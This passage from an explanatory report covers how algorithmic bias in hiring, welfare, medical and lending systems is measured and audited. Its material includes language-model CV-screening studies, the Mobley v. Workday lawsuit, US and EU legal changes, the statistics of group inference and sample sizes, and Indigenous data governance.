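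To test whether this pattern is specific to shared software, the researchers examined an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. However, the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The excess of total rejections in the pymetrics data therefore combines the effect of a shared vendor with real differences between applicants, and the researchers could not separate the two without a measure of applicant quality.

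### Changing the name on a CV

Employers now also use language models to read CVs. Researchers test these models by changing only the name, or one detail of the applicant's background, and running the model again, but their results conflict.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that three models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. Black men did worst. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots, including GPT-4o, score about 361,000 invented CVs. The chatbots scored women higher than similar men but Black men lower. These differences were enough to change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

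Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. Johann Gaebler and colleagues (2024) altered real applications for teaching jobs and found that models tended to rate women and minority candidates slightly higher. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points.

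Part of the difference comes from the kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which only score how similar a CV is to a job description, much as face recognition software scores two faces. A name raises or lowers that score, partly according to how often the name appears in the training text. The other researchers tested chatbots, which developers had trained on human preferences to avoid open prejudice. A Black-associated name signals race more openly than the dialect that drew harsh judgments from GPT-4. Preference training may have overcorrected for open signals, though none of the experiments isolates that cause.

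A chatbot's measured bias also depends on the task. Rozado's models, like those in the German dialect study, had to choose between two people. When they rated CVs one at a time, the advantage for women was negligible. His models also tended to choose whichever CV came first, so researchers who don't swap the order can mistake this tendency for prejudice. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in a bare prompt but stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. A model that passes a bias test with a laboratory prompt may therefore fail with an employer's actual prompt.

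The studies also used different jobs and names, which may explain some of the remaining difference in their results. An and colleagues used invented CVs, while Gaebler and colleagues used the fuller files of real teachers, where a name is a smaller part of what the model reads. A candidate's background can matter more than their name. When Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards and memberships to a CV, GPT-4 tended to rank the new version below the original, even though the new version listed more achievements.

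All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size and direction of the effect in current products are uncertain. A name test is also narrower than an impact ratio because it isolates the effect of the name. It cannot detect a model that gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks or degrees from certain colleges, which may be more common in one group.

### Whether human recruiters do better

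Vendors argue that people discriminate too, and good evidence supports them. Economists test for this by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the name. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that CVs with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.7% of the time in Boston and Chicago, compared with 6.5% for Black-sounding names, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.67. In 2017 Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined American field experiments since 1989 and found that white applicants got 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, with no decline over time.

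The 83,000-application experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) found a smaller average gap. Companies contacted about 25% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23% of those with Black-sounding names. The ratio of 0.92 would pass the four-fifths rule, but a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Pooling results across companies hides discrimination by people, as it does with software.

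The 7% of jobs where employers discriminated against Black names in this experiment and the 10.6% of pymetrics positions with adverse impact measure different things, so they don't show that software is worse. Kline and colleagues varied the name at random, so the name caused the gap, while pymetrics compared real people whose gameplay may have differed for many reasons. A fair comparison would have recruiters and software assess the same real applicants, then follow up the people each chose.

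Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared hiring models with human recruiters in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using one company's records. A standard model trained on past outcomes picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. Another model gave extra credit to applicants unlike those the company already knew about, to learn from them. It improved on the recruiters in both quality and diversity. So replacing recruiters with software can reduce bias or increase it, depending on whether the model is designed to favor applicants unlike those the company has already chosen.

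A human reviewer does not necessarily correct the software's bias. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI. When its recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a vendor's liability is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 at employers that used the software and got none. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and sued Workday in February 2023 after the agency dismissed his charge.

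Workday replied that it does not hire anyone. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Workday had objected that its tools worked differently for different employers, but *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that Lin held that using the system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants was a unified policy. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026.

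More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

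The Stanford-led study helps both sides. It shows that one vendor's models can disadvantage a group at many employers, but also that the effect varies from job to job, which is Workday's reason for opposing a single large claim. The applicants face a further obstacle because their expert did not analyse age. According to Workday, this was because the data the company handed over did not include applicants' ages.

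### Federal policy on disparate impact

Claims like these often rely on disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other traits, such a case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio helps only with the first step.

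In 2024 federal agencies jointly warned that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems. The Trump administration reversed course in 2025 with an executive order against disparate-impact liability, and the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission cut back its own use of the theory in August 2026, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

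The Justice Department set out its reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). The opinion calls the EEOC's guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination. Under the opinion, selection tests would be presumed to be related to the job, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice alone caused the gap.

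The worry about quotas is partly justified, since the easiest way to raise an impact ratio is to favour the group selected less often. But an employer can instead look for a model that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between groups, and apply it to everyone alike. The opinion makes even this risky, because it treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. An employer whose audit found a case like job X would therefore have a reason not to fix it.

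The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. The EEOC planned to rescind its guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), rescinding them would remove the accepted method for showing that a test is job-related, but Title VII would remain in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Some states are becoming stricter. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

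## What an audit needs in order to find this bias

New York's required audits compare selection rates. The American health program that predicted cost would have passed such an audit. Getting the necessary data is harder than choosing a better measure, because the system's owner usually controls the records needed to detect the bias, and those records often don't include which group each person belongs to.

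### What each kind of access can show

The audit that takes the least work relies on published documents. Anyone could read the race multiplier in the kidney equation, for example. Ragnedda and Ruiu point to a British standard under which public bodies publish a system's purpose, data and risks. Such documents describe what the owner meant to build, but they rarely give error rates by group, and they can be wrong. The Dutch tax authority wrongly assured its regulator that nationality played no part in choosing parents for extra checks.

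An outsider who can send queries to a system can test what it does, as researchers do when they change the name on a CV or put a tweet into another dialect. The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test on Facebook, using job adverts that targeted neither sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later found the delivery of job adverts discriminatory. Meta replied that its algorithms look for the people most interested in an advert. Outsiders could not tell how much of the gap that explained, because Meta holds the records of who clicked. Queries also can't show whether a score was right, because an invented applicant has no job performance to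 compare with it.

Records of real scores and later outcomes let an auditor calculate error rates and calibration, but the auditor can still miss a disparity by comparing the wrong people. Auditors commonly compare only applicants who are alike in some respect that seems legitimate, such as credit history. Grazioso and colleagues warn that this can hide a disparity if that respect is itself a proxy. The lender in the savings-circle example refused everyone without a credit record and accepted everyone with one. If an auditor compared only applicants with the same kind of record, the selection rates in the two communities would be identical, and the results would not show the 540 good payers refused in community B.

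An auditor with access to the model can change one input at a time, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, or search for combinations of traits that raise a score. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors limited to queries will miss failures that they could find by examining a model's internals. Auditors also need data on outcomes, since they could not have learned from the health program's code how ill its patients were.

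Owners often refuse access, citing privacy. If the owner runs the tests itself, as Amsterdam did, outsiders can partly check its totals by adding invented records whose results they can work out themselves.

### Who pays, and what follows a bad result

A system's owner usually pays for its audit and so helps decide what it examines. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, which makes the hiring games and had paid about $104,000 for the audit. Using the source code, they confirmed that the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule before release, with a reference group of past players. They had not agreed to examine whether the games predicted success at work. The later study of four million applications found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of positions. One likely reason is that the people who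 apply for a particular job differ from the reference group, so even an honest audit of the company's pre-release tests could miss this impact.

Journalists, campaigners and academics have done most of the audits that the system's owner didn't pay for. They choose their own questions but have difficulty getting access. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that public bodies use the purchase contract to require the vendor to hand over change logs and incident reports and to allow independent testing. A buyer has the most leverage before it signs. They also warn that an audit that starts after the owner has chosen the system's objective can find the system technically sound even when the policy it carries out is unfair.

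The response to a bad result has depended on who had the power to act and what they wanted. Amsterdam dropped its model, while British police chiefs soon undid their correction. An audit is more likely to lead to change if the system's owner agrees in writing beforehand which result would stop the system, because an owner who has already seen the figures will be strongly tempted to decide that the gap is tolerable.

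### When nobody recorded the group

Many owners never ask about ethnic origin, sometimes because the law discourages it. Auditors then guess. A common American method combines surname and address, using census figures for both. By Bayes' rule,

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of its white residents. The chance that a person with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. It works badly for American Indians, many of whom have English or Spanish surnames.

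Wrong guesses about who belongs to a group can hide a gap in error rates, especially when the group is small. Suppose there are 100,000 people whom a system should not flag, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority. The system wrongly flags 10% of the minority and 5% of everyone else. The auditor's method correctly identifies 80% of the minority and mistakes 5% of the majority for minority members.

| | Truly minority | Truly majority | Wrongly flagged | Measured false positive rate |
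|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred minority | 1,600 | 4,900 | 405 | 6.2% |
| Inferred majority | 400 | 93,100 | 4,695 | 5.0% |

Three quarters of the people classified as minority in this audit are from the majority, so the measured gap is 1.2 percentage points when the true gap is 5.

Guessing applicants' ethnic origin can also exaggerate a gap in refusal rates. A lender might refuse 30% of applicants from one segregated district and 10% of applicants everywhere else. If half the minority applicants and none of the majority applicants live in that district, the lender refuses 20% of the minority and 10% of the majority. An auditor who infers ethnic origin from addresses will count only applicants from the district as minority, and will report refusal rates of 30% and 10%. The reported gap is twice the real one because the address affects both the guess and the lender's decision.

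Jiahao Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, tested this on American mortgage applications that recorded race. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off. Counting each applicant as, say, 75% Black and 25% white tended to understate it. Because these errors tend to run in opposite directions, an auditor can use both methods to estimate a range for the gap. The US tax agency does not record race, so in 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used two methods of this kind to estimate how often it audited Black taxpayers. They put the rate at between 2.9 and 4.7 times that of other taxpayers, a large disparity even at the lower end, and checked their assumptions on people whose race appeared in voter records.

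Asking people directly is better when they trust whoever is asking. But those who decline may differ from those who answer, and most applicants in the pymetrics records had not stated their race.

### What European law allows and requires

European data protection law allows organisations to process special categories of data, including ethnic origin and health, only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, as Grazioso and colleagues note, so a company has less excuse for not testing for bias by sex or age.

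An exception in the EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive personal data to test for bias. It originally covered only providers, the developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, extended it to deployers, the organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and deployers of other AI. Its stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. The EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to allow this use only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps that condition. The tester must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, prevent reuse and record why it needed the sensitive data.

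Two further conditions could hinder an auditor. The European Union forbids other parties to access the sensitive data, which seems to push outside auditors towards Amsterdam's arrangement, where the owner runs the tests. The tester must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects people from misuse of their data, but it also makes it harder to check a year later whether the correction lasted, or to compensate people the old version harmed, as American hospitals did for kidney patients.

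The exception already applies, but the main duties do not yet. From 2 December 2027, providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit, education and welfare must examine their data for bias and take measures against it. The same duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without meeting the new requirements, though general discrimination law would still apply.

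Most high-risk systems will not need an outside audit, because their developers assess them. National equality bodies can get a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the company, but this helps only if somebody suspects a problem. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for these bodies, lists gaps in the data needed to measure bias as one of the unsolved difficulties.

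#### The draft standard on bias

The Act does not specify how to measure bias. A European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to fill that gap, and its draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must choose and justify a measure for each risk and set the error they will tolerate before they test. They record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical file. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once.

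Fixing the tolerance in advance improves on audits in which the owner sees the result first. But the draft requires testing only the data and the system's output; testing real-world outcomes is just a recommendation. A system like the health program, which predicted cost accurately, could therefore pass. The public also has no right to see the bias profile. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the specification reflects the builders' assumptions, as the health program's target of cost did, a test against it may not reveal them.

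Critics may have little time to change this. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, said in an update on their delayed AI standards that a draft with a positive consultation result could skip the final vote, and that they would address the comments in its next version. If prEN 18283 takes that route, objections from affected groups might not be addressed until the second edition. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

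### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of one group and 10% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.05, 0.10 and 0.075, this gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435. These must all be true negatives, people who do not have the outcome, since nobody else can be a false positive. Smaller gaps need far larger samples. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 people in each group.

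The table shows how large a random sample of true negatives must be to include 435 people from a group. The last column gives the group's size in a caseload of 30,000, about as many people as Rotterdam had on welfare.

| Group's share | Random sample needed | Members among 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 870 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 4,350 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 21,750 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 435,000 | 30 |

If one person in ten has the outcome, finding 21,750 true negatives takes a sample of about 24,200 people. But such a sample contains more than 21,000 people from the majority, enough to estimate the majority's rate almost exactly. The same formula, adjusted for unequal groups, then requires only about 190 people from the 2% group if that group has the higher rate, or a random sample of roughly 9,550 true negatives. The design that needs the fewest people deliberately selects 435 from each group, much as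 the British police laboratory gave each group an equal share of its test database. For this, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group before the test begins.

The last row is about the size of a combined group such as older Indigenous women. If Indigenous people are 2% of a caseload of 30,000, half of them are women and a tenth of those women are old, the group has only 30 people, so no sampling method will find 435 of them. If the system wrongly flags three of the 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A report of "no significant difference" for this group would mean almost nothing, but a reader could easily take it to mean there is no bias, so the accurate finding is "too few people to tell".

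Some statistical methods search every combination of traits for disparities. Grazioso and colleagues explain that one well-known version weights each disparity by the size of the subgroup, because rates in tiny groups are unreliable. This weighting is statistically sound, but severe treatment of a few people can then count for less than a slight disadvantage to many. Auditors can pool data from several years or cities, but this risks mixing places where the system behaves differently. They can also change one trait on thousands of existing records, which doesn't require a minimum number of real people from the group. If the group has only 30 people, an auditor could also read their files.

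### A fair result in one place may not hold in another

The same model can have equal error rates for two groups at one hospital and unequal rates at another. Suppose software for reading chest X-rays wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients in an ordinary clinic and 15% of those X-rayed with a portable machine in the emergency department. At the first hospital, half of the healthy patients in each ethnic group are X-rayed in the emergency department, so both groups have a false positive rate of 10%. At the second, 20% of healthy majority patients and 80% of healthy minority patients are X-rayed there, so the rates are 7% and 13%.

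Networks pick up on such local arrangements. John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from another. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third. A network could also correctly identify which of the two systems had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time, so it could use the hospital system as a clue to the disease. The study measured accuracy and did not compare patient groups.

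Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) compared groups in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six chest X-ray collections from around the world, as well as images of skin and eyes. Standard corrections closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer on data from elsewhere. Frances Ding and colleagues (2021) found the same problem outside medicine. They trained a model on Californian census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and adjusted it to treat racial groups more equally by a chosen measure. When they applied it to other states, the gap between racial groups varied unpredictably.

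These results are a good reason to test again at each new site, and after any large change in who uses the system. But a rural clinic may not see the 435 healthy patients from a minority required by the calculation above, even in a decade. It can at least check whether its patients resemble those in the original test. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, propose setting out the expected share of each group in advance and then comparing it with the people the system affects. They work for Eticas, which sells audits. The comparison is cheap and can reveal that a group is missing altogether, but two hospitals with the same mix of patients may still differ in how they X-ray them. In the example above, the clinic would learn more by counting how many people in each group come through the emergency department.

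### Letting affected people choose the tests

Auditors test for the harms they think of and can miss others. In 2020 Twitter users complained that the site's automatic cropping of pictures favoured white faces. The company's researchers tested for differences by race and sex, but not by age, disability or script, and reported modest differences in favour of white people and women. In August 2021 Twitter opened the cropping model to the public and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for finding other harms. The winning entry showed that the model favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Others found that it could crop out elderly and disabled people, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic in pictures containing both.

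Michelle Lam and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool for people without technical training. A participant rates a small number of online comments, and the software predicts how that person would rate thousands more, then picks out topics on which a toxicity classifier disagrees with the participant. The seventeen people who tried it found problems that expert audits had already reported, as well as some that experts had underreported, including veiled hatred that the classifier missed and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly flagged.

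Seventeen people are too few to establish an error rate, and some of the disagreements may have come from the software's guesses about their opinions. Findings like these are best treated as hypotheses for a larger test. Unlike a standard audit, this work requires organisers to find participants, whom they should pay, and some participants will spend hours reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. Whoever picks the participants also influences which harms come up, and the loudest members of a community may not be the ones a system treats worst. Still, the top Twitter prize was tiny compared with the cost of most professional audits. European law lets the organisation that uses a system decide whether to involve affected groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act's impact assessments encourage those groups to take part only "where appropriate".

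### Indigenous control of data

Some Indigenous peoples claim the right to govern data about themselves as a people, including who may collect it and what anyone may conclude from it. First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998. An international alliance of Indigenous researchers published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics in 2019.

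In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave university researchers blood samples for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Individual consent forms had not protected the tribe from conclusions about it as a group.

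Indigenous control can also fill gaps that outsiders leave in the data. In the 1990s, several major Canadian surveys excluded people living on reserves, and First Nations began their own health survey. An auditor who relied on the national surveys would have had no figures for those communities. Little published evidence yet shows whether audits under Indigenous control find more algorithmic bias than other audits.

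Collective control of records can conflict with the interests of a member who wants a system tested. Jeffrey Ewert needed the prison service to compare its scores with the later records of Indigenous prisoners. If a governing body had refused to let those records be used, the service could have blamed the refusal for the missing research and kept using the tools. A Métis prisoner might also reasonably ask which body speaks for him. But the usual alternative leaves the decision to the institution being examined, which in Ewert's case did not do the research.

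As a compromise, a community organisation can hold the records, run code that the auditor and the community have agreed on, and release only totals. Even totals can identify people in very small communities. In a group of 30, a table of wrong flags by age and sex may point to one woman whom everyone knows, so the community may prefer to see the result without publishing it.
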